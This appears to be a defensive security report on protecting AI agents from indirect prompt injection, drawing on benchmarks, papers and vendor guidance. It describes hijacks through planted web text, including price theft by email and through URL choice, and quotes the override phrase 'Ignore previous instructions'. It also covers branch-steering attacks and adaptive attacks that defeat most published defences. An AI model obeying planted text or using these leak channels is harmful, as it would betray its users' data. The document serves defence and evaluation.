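Yang and colleagues also tried prompting the agent to prefer the least privileged tool and to retry before moving to a stronger one. This lowered the rate, but the effect weakened once tools began to fail. Training worked better. They first trained models to imitate examples of careful tool choice, then rewarded them for finishing tasks with ordinary tools and penalised them for escalating early. The rate for Qwen3-8B fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, and the lowest rate among the three trained models was 18.9%.

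On general benchmarks, this training lowered knowledge and mathematics scores by about 2% at most. On a test of tool selection, one model lost about 4% of its score and another gained slightly. No test measured whether the training made agents worse at completing tasks.

Even the best trained model chose too powerful a tool in almost one scenario in five. A deployer can reduce that rate to zero without any training by removing the powerful tools. The agent then can't complete the occasional task for which the ordinary tools really are inadequate, a kind of task that Yang and colleagues deliberately excluded.

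### Access that outlasts its purpose

The fifth step of the procedure is to end each grant when the part of the task that needed it is done. This is easy to neglect because leftover access causes no visible trouble. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies this problem in coding agents, which read and change the files of a software project. The paper's system, PORTICO, checks every tool call against a written contract for the task. The contract lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, what ends each later grant, and what the agent may never do.

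Suppose the agent has to add a time limit to one file of a program and carry the change over to a second. It starts with access to the first file and its tests. When it asks for the second file, PORTICO checks the contract and issues a temporary handle, a reference that works only for that file and that grant. Once the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handle. Only events outside the model, such as a test result or a person's approval, determine how long access lasts, so the agent can't extend it by saying the work is unfinished or end it by claiming success.

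Santos-Grueiro isolated the effect of ending grants by comparing PORTICO with a version that issued the same grants at the same moments but never cancelled them. Both completed the work in all ten runs. When the agent then tried to reread a file after its grant should have ended, PORTICO blocked it every time and the other version allowed it every time. In six further cases, a model received a planted instruction to reuse old access to change files, alter the project's version history or contact an outside server. PORTICO blocked all six attempts, and the other version allowed them all. These few cases show that the mechanism works, but they don't measure how often an agent would misuse leftover access.

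On 37 coding tasks, each run five times, agents completed 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO and 180 with an allowlist (a fixed list of permitted resources), though about 8% of the allowlist runs strayed outside the task. When agents had only their narrow starting access and could not request more, success fell to 21%. A deployer who follows the first four steps strictly and gives agents no way to request more access could expect similarly low success wherever tasks vary.

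Across fourteen tasks drawn from public Python projects, every arrangement completed all the work without a violation, including one that gave the agent full access, so PORTICO showed no safety advantage on these tasks. In further runs with several models, agents completed 31 of 42 tasks under PORTICO and all 42 when grants lasted for the whole task. Some contracts ended access too early or offered no way to renew it, and some models didn't request access again. Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long the contracts take to write, which could matter as much to a small company as the lost tasks.

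Other designs for restricting agents have also varied widely in how much they reduce task success. In tests by Ji and colleagues, an earlier system called IsolateGPT, which assigns a separate language model to each tool, reduced task success by up to 34%. Their system, which labels tools and enforces fixed rules about how information may move between them, matched the task success of an unprotected agent.

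Cancelling access doesn't clear the model's context, so the fifth step limits only how much more a hijacked agent can collect.

### Putting a price on a tool

The procedure can still leave a tool that is both useful and dangerous, as web fetching is for the purchasing assistant. A rough calculation helps to decide whether it is worth having:

expected monthly loss = hostile pages met × attack success rate × loss per hijack

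The attack success rate is the share of attempts that hijack the agent, which the deployer has to estimate by testing. All figures in this example are invented. The assistant fetches 20,000 pages a month, and 1 in 10,000 is hostile, so it fetches 2 hostile pages a month. If 5% of attacks succeed, there are 0.1 hijacks a month, or one every ten months on average. A hijack costs the manufacturer $200,000 if the assistant can access the price database and $2,000 if it can't. Fetching pages saves $16,000 a month in staff time.

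| Invented monthly figures | With the price database | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacks | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Loss per hijack | $200,000 | $2,000 |
| Expected loss | $20,000 | $200 |
| Saving from web fetching | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Net result | −$4,000 | +$15,800 |

On these figures, web fetching is worth granting only if the assistant can't reach the database. The manufacturer should give up web fetching rather than the database if price lookups save it more than $15,800 a month. It might also get most of both benefits by using two agents, one that fetches delivery times and another that looks up prices and never sees a web page.

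The result with the database is sensitive to numbers that nobody knows well. Either an attack success rate of 4% instead of 5% or a hostile-page rate of 1 in 12,500 would reduce the expected loss to $16,000, which equals the saving. The result without the database is much less sensitive, since the expected loss would have to grow eightyfold to cancel the saving. When the inputs are this uncertain, a deployer should trust a decision more if it would hold despite large errors than if it depends on a single percentage point.

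An average also obscures how uneven the losses would be. In most months the manufacturer would lose nothing, but a hijack would cost it $200,000, and the chance of at least one in a year is about 70%. A large company might accept that risk for a big enough saving, while a small one might not survive the loss. The formula also covers only hijacks through web pages, so the deployer has to add the expected cost of the agent making mistakes or exceeding its authority on its own.

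### How common hostile pages are

No measurement supports the rate of 1 page in 10,000, although several teams have searched the live web for planted instructions. Google looked for known injection patterns in Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages. According to SecurityWeek, it used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false matches. It found pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, search engine optimisation, helpful guidance for agents, and some malicious attacks. An extract in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* mentions pages with commands to delete every file on the user's machine, which Google thought unlikely to succeed. Most of the people who planted the instructions seemed to be experimenting or joking, and they had not adopted the advanced methods in recent research. But the malicious category grew by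 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

For *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, the security company Forcepoint searched public sites for telltale phrases such as "Ignore previous instructions". It verified ten cases, whose aims included financial fraud, destroying data and stealing access keys. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did find the same templates on several domains, and took this as a sign of organised tooling. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has reported its first sighting of an injection meant to get an advertisement past an AI reviewer.

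The academic study *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) examined part of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, along with 3,346 page snapshots from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected systems. The snapshots are useful for studying attackers' techniques, but they can't show how common injections are because the researchers selected only snapshots with signs of injection.

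A deployer can't put such counts directly into the formula. Searches for known phrases miss attacks in new wording and pick up pranks that would never cost anyone money. A 32% rise doesn't show how common the attacks were before it. Agents also don't visit pages at random. The purchasing assistant spends most of its time on suppliers' product pages, where planted text might be much rarer than on the web as a whole, or much more common if a supplier has something to gain.

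### When an attacker picks the target

In the formula, the agent encounters hostile pages at the same rate whatever tools it has. That is reasonable for the pranks and untargeted attacks that Google mostly found, because the people behind them don't know which agents will visit. But an attacker targeting this particular manufacturer will put in more effort when there is more to gain from a hijack, so the number of hostile pages depends on the loss per hijack, and the two can't be set separately.

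Consider a supplier that is negotiating with the manufacturer and wants to know what its competitors charge. The assistant visits the supplier's website as part of its job. Suppose it does so 40 times a month, another invented figure, and the supplier plants a passage on every page to extract those prices. If each visit gives the supplier an independent 5% chance of success, the probability of at least one success within the month is about 87%, even if the supplier never revises the passage. This probability doesn't depend on how common hostile pages are across the web.

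Removing the price database therefore lowers risk by more than the formula implies, because it removes the supplier's reason to attack as well as reducing the loss from each hijack, as the table shows. Adding a valuable data source makes each hijack more damaging and attracts more attempts. A deployer who uses the same exposure rate to compare two sets of tools will underestimate the risk of the more powerful set.

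Against a determined attacker, it is better to ignore the exposure rate and assume that a hijack will happen. If the manufacturer couldn't bear a $200,000 loss, it should not give any agent that reads external web pages access to the price database, however rare hostile pages are.

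## Granting a tool in a limited form

The manufacturer could restore web fetching with limits. The purchasing assistant could read stored copies of pages, visit only known suppliers' sites, or leave its emails for a person to send. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for companies, offers a useful measure for comparing these arrangements, the "maximum completed effect". This is the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before it needs another independent decision. In the manufacturer's test, it was the loss of the price data. Limits can reduce this effect by keeping planted text away from the model, denying the agent access to the prices, or preventing it from sending them out.

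### Limited access to the web

A cached page is a copy that someone saved earlier. When the agent requests a page, the software takes the copy from storage and contacts no website, so an attacker never receives a price hidden in the requested address. Planted text still gets in if it was on the page when someone saved it. Caching alone would not have protected the manufacturer's prices, which leaked by email. Cached pages can also be outdated or missing. A delivery time saved last week may be wrong, and a small valve maker's page may not be in storage at all. If the deployer fetches missing pages on demand, prices can leak through addresses again, because an attacker can get the agent to request one that nobody has saved.

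With a site allowlist, the agent's web traffic goes through a program that blocks every site not on the list. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) shows settings for Codex, the company's coding agent, that combine an allowlist with a choice of request types. A developer could use them to let the agent retrieve pages but not submit forms. An allowlist keeps out most hostile pages and blocks direct connections to an attacker's server. However, someone has to maintain the list, and a buyer who finds a new supplier has to wait for the supplier's site to be added.

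The list doesn't help when a permitted site is the source of the attack. For example, a supplier that wants its competitors' prices is on the list because the manufacturer does business with it. Outsiders can also plant text on a permitted site where anyone can post, and if the agent can post there too, they can collect data from its posts. Data can also escape without a connection to a forbidden site. Before connecting, a computer looks up the site's numerical address, and the name it looks up can contain stolen data. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* therefore recommends sending these lookups only to designated, trusted servers.

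A deployer can also restrict fetching to addresses that the user typed or a search returned. The software records those addresses and requires an exact match, so a hijacked assistant can't add a price to an address. Chrome has a similar check, which Parker says restricts addresses written by the model to known, public ones. Requiring an exact match also stops the agent from following links, which is inconvenient when the delivery times are one click away from the supplier's home page.

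Even this restriction leaves a small leak, because the choice of address conveys information. Suppose an attacker publishes 1,000 pages, numbered 000 to 999, and a search returns them all. A hijacked assistant can disclose a three-digit price to the attacker by opening the page with that number. In general, k fetches from N permitted pages can reveal up to k × log₂ N bits, which here is about 10 bits per fetch. Capping the number of fetches per task therefore limits the leak.

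The manufacturer can restrict the tool further because it knows which pages the assistant needs. A tool could take a supplier's name and return that supplier's delivery page, using an address from the company's records. The model would never write an address, so an outside attacker could not direct it to a hostile page or receive data through the request. A supplier could still plant text on its own page.

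### Code in a sandbox

NVIDIA's security testers consider three sandbox controls mandatory for agents that run code: blocking connections to arbitrary sites, blocking changes to files outside the agent's workspace, and blocking changes to configuration files anywhere. The first keeps an attacker from sending out stolen data or operating the machine remotely. The other two keep a hijacked agent from getting commands run outside the sandbox later. Some configuration files contain commands that other programs run automatically, so an agent that edits one can have its own command run with the user's full permissions. NVIDIA would not let the agent edit these files even with the user's approval, so a person has to make any changes by hand.

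The operating system should enforce the limits, because a check on the agent's commands is easy to evade. Such a check might allow "run the tests" without detecting that a test starts another program that contacts an outside server. Operating-system limits apply to every program in the sandbox, however it started.

Sandboxed code without outbound network access can't download a missing library or look up documentation, so someone has to install what it needs in advance. Many sandboxes share the host computer's kernel, the core of its operating system, and a flaw in the kernel can let hostile code escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so it isolates the code better. Some products sandbox only the commands an agent runs, not its other tools. A sandbox that stays in use for months accumulates old files and passwords, so NVIDIA advises deployers to destroy and rebuild it regularly.

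Passwords and access keys should stay outside the sandbox. NVIDIA recommends starting with few or none inside and using a credential broker, a separate program that supplies short-lived access when a task requires it. A hijacked agent then can't steal a permanent password for the attacker to use later, though it can still misuse its temporary access until it expires. A broker would have made no difference in the manufacturer's test, because the assistant only had to make a query it was allowed to make.

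### Read-only and short-lived access to accounts

OpenAI's enterprise guide advises companies not to give agents long-lived or shared credentials. When a user assigns a task, the system should create a token that records who asked and what the task permits. The agent's software exchanges this token for a narrower, short-lived credential that works for one resource and one kind of action. For example, the credential could let the purchasing assistant look up one supplier's prices for ten minutes. The database would then reject requests for other suppliers' prices, even if the instruction planted in the page had completely hijacked the model.

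Such a narrow permission takes work to build, since the database must be able to enforce it. Agents on long tasks will also need to request access again. In an emergency, stopping the agent may leave a token valid in another service, and cancelling the token doesn't stop work already under way. OpenAI wants responders to be able to do both.

Read-only access prevents an agent from altering records but does little against an attacker who only wants to read them, so it would not have protected the price database. Read-only access to the email account would have stopped the theft, because the assistant could not have sent any messages. A buyer would then have to send each reply, which takes up some of the time the assistant saves. Access may also stop being read-only, because an update can give a connector, the software that links an agent to an outside service, the ability to write. OpenAI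 advises companies to block new actions until the connector's owner has reviewed them.

An agent can take a harmful action without exceeding its technical permissions. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoicing can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be permitted, but the renewal signs the company up to a contract that nobody asked for. OpenAI's answer is to require independent approval for a new commitment.

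### Asking a person first

With human approval, the software pauses before a consequential action until someone accepts or refuses it. If the buyer had seen that the assistant was about to email a table of prices to an unknown address, the attack would probably have failed at its last step. Approval can't undo what the agent has already read, and it covers only the actions that trigger it, so a rule for emails doesn't stop the agent from leaking a price in a web address.

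People also get used to approving requests. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) predicted that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and NVIDIA warns of the same habit among developers. Neither source measures how often this happens. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) cites a single case, in which the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing attack when he was tired from jet lag. A high approval rate wouldn't prove carelessness, because most requests deserve approval. A deployer can estimate carelessness better by planting requests that its reviewers should refuse and counting how many they approve.

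That number can decide whether the tool is worth having. In the invented figures used earlier, web fetching saved $16,000 a month and caused an expected loss of $20,000 when the assistant could reach the price database. Suppose a person now reviews all 600 emails the assistant writes each month, at two minutes each and $40 an hour, for a total of $800. If stolen prices can leave only by email and the reviewer catches a share c of the thefts, then

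net monthly result = $16,000 − $800 − $20,000 × (1 − c)

The manufacturer comes out ahead if the reviewer catches more than 24% of the thefts. It gains $13,200 a month at a 90% catch rate and loses $2,800 a month at 10%. The catch rate will probably fall over time, because a reviewer who reads hundreds of harmless emails for each bad one has little reason to stay alert.

The remedy is to send the reviewer fewer requests, with more detail in each. OpenAI's guide recommends that each request include the proposed effect, the resource affected and the destination. "Send 214 supplier prices to an address outside the company" is much easier to refuse than "Use email". The manufacturer could require approval only for emails that have attachments, contain figures from the price database or go to new recipients. If that leaves 30 requests a month, the reviewer has time to read them properly, but any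 email a hijacked agent sends outside those categories will go out without review.

NVIDIA and OpenAI give somewhat different advice on how long an approval should last. NVIDIA says that software should never save an approval for a dangerous action, because an attacker can exploit it later. OpenAI prefers time-limited grants to permanent ones, which allows some reuse. Asking every time is safer in theory, but users more quickly get into the habit of approving requests without reading them. NVIDIA recommends settling routine actions in advance with allowlists, so that few requests reach a person.

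An agent can also plan its work to need fewer approvals. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) tested such a design, PRUDENTIA, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted attacks. PRUDENTIA typically completed more tasks than other secure designs when the test allowed very few human interventions, and generally performed comparably when interventions were unlimited.

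### Separating reading from acting

Another approach is to split the agent between two language models so that the one that reads untrusted content has no tools. In Willison's 2023 proposal, a privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never reads untrusted content. A quarantined model reads that content instead. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them under labels.

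Suppose a buyer asks for a summary of the latest supplier email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller stores it as $VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as $VAR2, and displays it to the buyer. The privileged model receives only the two labels, so text in the email can't make it do anything.

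Willison himself called the solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model defeats it. The quarantined model can also still write something that deceives the user. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes a further weakness. If the quarantined model has to find the address to send a document to, planted text can make it return the attacker's address. The privileged model then follows its original plan but sends the document to the attacker.

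### CaMeL on the purchasing assistant

The same DeepMind paper introduced CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". CaMeL keeps the two models but has the privileged one write the whole plan as a short program before any untrusted content arrives. A special interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a security policy before each tool call.

Suppose a buyer asks the assistant to answer the latest email from a supplier, using the delivery time on the supplier's website. The privileged model might write this plan, simplified here:

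```
message = read_latest_email(supplier)
page    = fetch_delivery_page(supplier)
days    = quarantined_model("Find the delivery time in days", page,
                            answer_type=whole_number)
body    = quarantined_model("Answer this message", message, days)
send_email(recipient=supplier.address, body=body)
```

The supplier's address comes from the manufacturer's own records. As the program runs, the interpreter tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. The manufacturer could set these tags:

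| Value | Source | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| `message` | The supplier, untrusted | The manufacturer and this supplier |
| `page` | The supplier's website, untrusted | Anyone |
| `days` | Derived from `page`, untrusted | Anyone |
| `body` | Derived from `message` and `days`, untrusted | The manufacturer and this supplier |
| A competitor's price, if the plan used one | The price database, trusted | The manufacturer only |

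A value made from several others keeps all their sources, and only people who may read every part may read the result. If R(x) is the set of permitted readers of x, then

R(body) = R(message) ∩ R(days)

The policy for `send_email` could require that the recipient belong to R(body) and that the recipient's address come from a trusted source.

Now the page contains the testers' passage. The plan has no step that queries the price database, and the passage can't add one because the privileged model finished the plan before the software fetched the page. The quarantined model reads the passage, but it has no tools and must return a whole number, so the passage can at most cause it to return a false delivery time.

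If the buyer had asked the assistant to write to the contact address on the website, the plan would have taken the recipient from `page`. Planted text could then supply the attacker's address, as in the attack on the dual-model pattern. The interpreter would detect that the address came from an untrusted source and refuse to send the email or ask the buyer to approve it.

The tags also help when there is no attacker. If the assistant quoted a competitor's price in an email to negotiate a better deal, `body` would inherit the price's restriction and the interpreter would block the email.

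CaMeL doesn't guarantee that the email is sensible. The quarantined model writes the reply after reading the supplier's message, so text planted in that message could make the reply accept a 20% price increase. The policy would still allow the email because its recipient is a permitted reader. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists such manipulated output among the gaps to close before companies deploy the system, along with CaMeL's trust in the user's first prompt. If the buyer pastes a supplier's text into the request, the privileged model will treat it as the buyer's words.

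CaMeL also makes the assistant less flexible. If the delivery page shows that times depend on the postcode, an ordinary agent can look up the postcode and try again, but CaMeL can do this only if its plan already included that step. Someone also has to write and update the policies. The DeepMind researchers acknowledge this burden and the risk that users will tire of approval requests.

### How CaMeL has performed since

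In the June 2025 version of their paper, the DeepMind researchers reported that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Later tests found larger drops in task completion. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, ran an adapted version of CaMeL on the same benchmark. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the adapted CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. Part of the difference from 2025 may come from the adaptation, since CaMeL is sensitive to its setup. The privileged model has to write code to handle results it hasn't seen, so it needs an exact description of what each tool returns.

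Much of CaMeL's protection comes from its policy checks. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL with the checks turned off, and 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. A fixed plan offers little protection if the user asks the agent to obey a document. Two attacks got past the fixed plan with the checks off because the task was to read a file and follow its instructions exactly, so the agent wrote a plan that could carry out whatever the file requested.

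*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested the design with newer models in October. The tests used systems in which a coordinating agent assigns work to specialised ones, with no CaMeL policies. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the agent committed to a plan before seeing the data. Stronger models seem to plan better for data they haven't seen, so the drop in completion rate may keep shrinking.

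The same paper warns that a system of agents can be insecure even when each agent is secure by itself. This would apply if the manufacturer used one agent for web pages and another for prices. In one test, a coordinating agent obtained information about job applicants from a database agent, then told a messaging agent to send a summary to a colleague. The database contained a planted instruction. The first two agents treated it as data, but the coordinator put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which trusted the whole request and also emailed the data to an outsider.

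Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by sending instructions and data through separate channels, with an interpreter that refuses any instruction that depends on a tool's output. They then ran 949 attacks per model on an adapted AgentDojo:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | With separate channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
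| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The percentages are attack success rates. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this may reflect weak attacks in the benchmark. The separate channels reduced completion of the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 points on average. Their interpreter also has a flaw that Garby, Gordon and Sands found in the original. When untrusted data determines whether the program changes a variable, for example, the interpreter can miss this indirect dependency and mark the variable as trusted.

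Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are harder to protect this way. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the privileged model writes a plan with branches for what might appear, such as a cookie banner. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with 5 on AgentDojo, and the design retained at most 57% of the performance of frontier models. Attackers could not add actions, but they could trick the agent into taking the wrong branch, for example by disguising an advertisement as a cookie banner. Policies help little here because a click at a given point on the screen could have any effect.

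*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) presents a defence called COBRA. On the 86 tasks shared with the earlier benchmark, COBRA completed 36, and the corresponding system by Foerster and colleagues completed 22. COBRA had up to five attempts at each task, so a user who needs the first attempt to work should expect a lower completion rate.

For agents with ordinary tools, *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole plan before it starts. Suppose the manufacturer requires a person's approval before any payment. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when the plan reached the payment. CaMeLoT examines every path through the plan first and sends any path that breaks the rule back to the model for repair. It simplifies loops to make this possible, so it may reject some safe plans.

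### Chrome's checking model and site limits

Google's Chrome browser borrows from the dual-model pattern and CaMeL but doesn't set the plan in advance. Its planning model reads web pages and chooses each action as it goes, so a page can still hijack it. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, compares each proposed action with the user's goal and can veto it. Parker explains that the critic receives only metadata about the action, never the raw page, so text on a page can't reach it directly. After a veto, the planning model tries again, and after repeated failures Chrome returns control to the user.

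If the purchasing assistant had such a critic, the critic would probably veto an email to an unknown address during a task about one supplier. It might miss competitors' prices in a reply to the right supplier, since it has less context than the planner. The critic is also a language model and can make mistakes. OpenAI's guide says such advisory checks should never be the only protection against an action that must not happen automatically.

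Chrome also limits which sites the agent can access. In the design Parker described in December 2025, a separate function that never sees web content decides which sites are relevant to each task. The agent can only read some of these sites, but can also click and type on others. Chrome hides content embedded from unrelated sites from the agent, so an advertisement can't deliver planted text. The first release tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act, which may be why Roesner and Kohlbrenner found Chrome's agent reading embedded content from another site a few weeks after Parker's description.

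Chrome asks the user before the agent visits banking or medical sites on a fixed list, and before it signs in with a saved password, which the model can't read directly. It also tries to stop before purchases, payments and messages, but relies partly on models to recognise them. On 4 August, Berschadski (2026) described the same main layers in *Future Mode Part 2* and wrote that the critic vetoes a hijacked action "instantly". A day later, Zenity presented its attacks on Chrome and other browsers. Google's accounts of the design don't include an attack success rate.

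### Lockdown Mode and the "Elevated Risk" labels

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT takes the simpler approach of turning features off. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and began offering it to personal accounts in June. Browsing uses only cached pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The mode also limits or disables images in responses, Deep Research, Agent Mode, live connectors, file downloads and network access from Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace. These limits apply whether or not a model recognises an attack.

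Lockdown Mode is meant to stop data from leaving. A cached page can still contain planted text that makes ChatGPT give a wrong answer. Administrators can permit particular apps, and particular actions within them, because some work depends on them. Stolen data may leave through a permitted app that sends messages. OpenAI says most users don't need the mode and recommends it for people at higher risk, such as executives and security teams.

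OpenAI attaches an "Elevated Risk" label to certain features in ChatGPT, Codex and the Atlas browser, and lets users decide whether to use them. In Codex, the label appears beside the network access setting, with an explanation of the risks and when access is appropriate. OpenAI says it will remove a label once it determines that security advances have "sufficiently mitigated those risks for general use". OpenAI doesn't specify in the announcement what test would establish this or how low the attack success rate would have to be.

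## Testing how often an agent can be hijacked

The attack success rate depends so much on the rules of the test that a single document can support both a rate below 1% and a rate above 60% for the same model. A deployer needs to find out how the testers arrived at a rate before using it to decide about a tool.

### How a test is built

Each test case combines a task for the agent, a place where hostile text can appear, a goal for the attacker and a way to check whether the attacker reached it. To test the purchasing assistant's web-fetch tool, the manufacturer could ask it to answer a supplier's question about a valve order by looking up the delivery time on a copy of the supplier's website. Testers could write anything in the page's product description to try to make the assistant send a competitor's price outside the company. The manufacturer would fill a test copy of the database with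 made-up prices, and a program would search every outgoing email and requested web address for them.

AgentDojo, the benchmark on which researchers tested CaMeL, follows this plan. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released it in 2024. It simulates an office with email and files, a chat workspace, a bank and a travel-booking service. The original version paired 97 user tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 attack cases. In a banking case, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and the file might also contain an attacker's instruction to transfer money to someone else. One function checks whether the simulated bank shows the payment the user wanted, and another checks for the attacker's transfer. The benchmark reports three results: the share of tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share it completes during one, and the share of attacks that reach their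 goal.

Checking the outcome with an ordinary program is safer than asking another language model to judge it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, warn that such judges can be fooled, and they verified all their successful attacks by hand. A program's check can also be too narrow. If the assistant collected the competitors' prices and failed only because it mistyped the attacker's address, the test above would count the attack as a failure. An agent can also escape an attack by never opening the page that contains it. For its browser test, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, therefore chose environments in which the agent always sees the attack.

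AgentDojo's stock attacks are public and fixed, so a model can score well against them and still be hijacked by new ones. GPT-5.5 resisted every AgentDojo attack in the tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, but on a newer benchmark it was hijacked 20.8% of the time within 15 attempts.

The security company Gray Swan built the newer benchmark, Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI), with the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and several model developers. It extends a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* Participants attacked frontier models in 28 new scenarios, including coding and operating a computer through its screen. They aimed to cause irreversible harms such as stealing data, destroying it or making payments. The organisers removed duplicates and kept 1,130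 attacks that worked well across different models.

Other tests use longer or more realistic tasks. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* uses office work such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. For Chrome's agent, Google built an isolated imitation of the web with thousands of simulated sites. According to Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents*, the agent requests a site's real address and the software serves the imitation, so the agent can't tell from the address that it is being tested.

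In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark that covers attacks developing over several sessions. A test that starts each case with the agent's memory empty would miss a hijack that works through that memory.

### How one agent can score 1% and 60%

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety document it published with the model in July 2026, also reports browser results for the older Opus 4.8. Attackers had ten attempts in each of 129 environments. These are the results when the model reasoned at length before acting:

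| Claude Opus 4.8 in the browser | Attempts that succeeded | Environments with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | 31.5% | 81 of 129 (63%) |
| With auto mode | 0.08% | 1 of 129 (0.8%) |

Auto mode is a set of safeguards around the model. One inspects tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them, and another blocks dangerous tool calls. Someone could truthfully report that attackers broke into fewer than 1% of the environments or more than 60% of them, depending on which result they chose to cite.

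The number of attempts accounts for the difference between the two columns. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 31.5% and k = 10, this gives about 98%, or 126 of the 129 environments. The attackers broke only 81, so their successes must have clustered. About half of all attempts worked in those 81 environments and none worked in the other 48, so the average rate describes neither group well. The earlier estimate that a supplier with 40 chances a month would succeed with probability 87% assumed independent attempts. If 5% is an average over easy and hard cases, 87% is too high for suppliers on average, but too low for a supplier whose pages are of a kind the assistant handles badly.

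Deployers should look for an attack success rate measured over about as many attempts as an attacker could make against their own agent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in a Gray Swan test succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. The one-attempt rate is relevant to a page the agent visits once, and the hundred-attempt rate to someone who can keep sending it messages.

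Test results also depend on whether the attacks were fixed or adaptive, meaning the attacker revised them in response to the defence. Fixed attacks are easy to run and repeat, so they are useful for checking whether a new version of an agent has become worse, but they can make a defence look far stronger than it is. The IPI benchmark allows many attempts but draws them from a stored collection, so a new model faces attacks written before it existed.

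The safeguards in the test have to match those in the deployment. Anthropic ran the browser test in its product Claude Cowork, which always has some safeguards on, so the rate without safeguards measures the model alone. A manufacturer that built its own assistant on the same model would have to find out which safeguards came with the model.

A low hijacking rate is of little use if the agent also stops doing its job. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test of PromptGuard, a program that discards any email or document it flags as hostile. PromptGuard blocked nearly every attack of a certain kind, but the agent completed only 16.19% of users' tasks because PromptGuard had discarded data the agent needed. Anthropic's browser table doesn't report completed tasks, so it doesn't show how much legitimate work auto mode blocked.

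A usable result for the purchasing assistant might look like this, with invented figures. The testers knew the defences and had 20 attempts at each of 50 supplier tasks, and they could revise their text between attempts. When the assistant could fetch pages only from known suppliers' sites, the testers extracted a price in 9 of the 1,000 attempts, spread across 3 tasks. The assistant completed 46 of the 50 tasks when it was not attacked and 43 when it was.

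### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Nasr and colleagues published the most thorough demonstration of the difference between fixed and adaptive attacks in October 2025. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tried to break twelve published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Some of the defences were against jailbreaks, in which the user is the one trying to make the model break its developer's rules.

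The team produced attacks in four ways. Three were automated. One used the model's internal calculations to improve the text, one trained a language model by rewarding it for successful attacks, and one repeatedly altered the most promising texts and kept the best. The fourth was an online competition with more than 500 participants. In every case, the attacker proposed a text, saw how the system responded and revised the text.

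| Defence | How it is meant to work | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to attend to it | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO (jailbreaks) | Adds a specially optimised instruction | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers (jailbreaks) | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
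| StruQ | Trains the model on attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector flags hostile text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | A separate detector flags hostile text | 71% |
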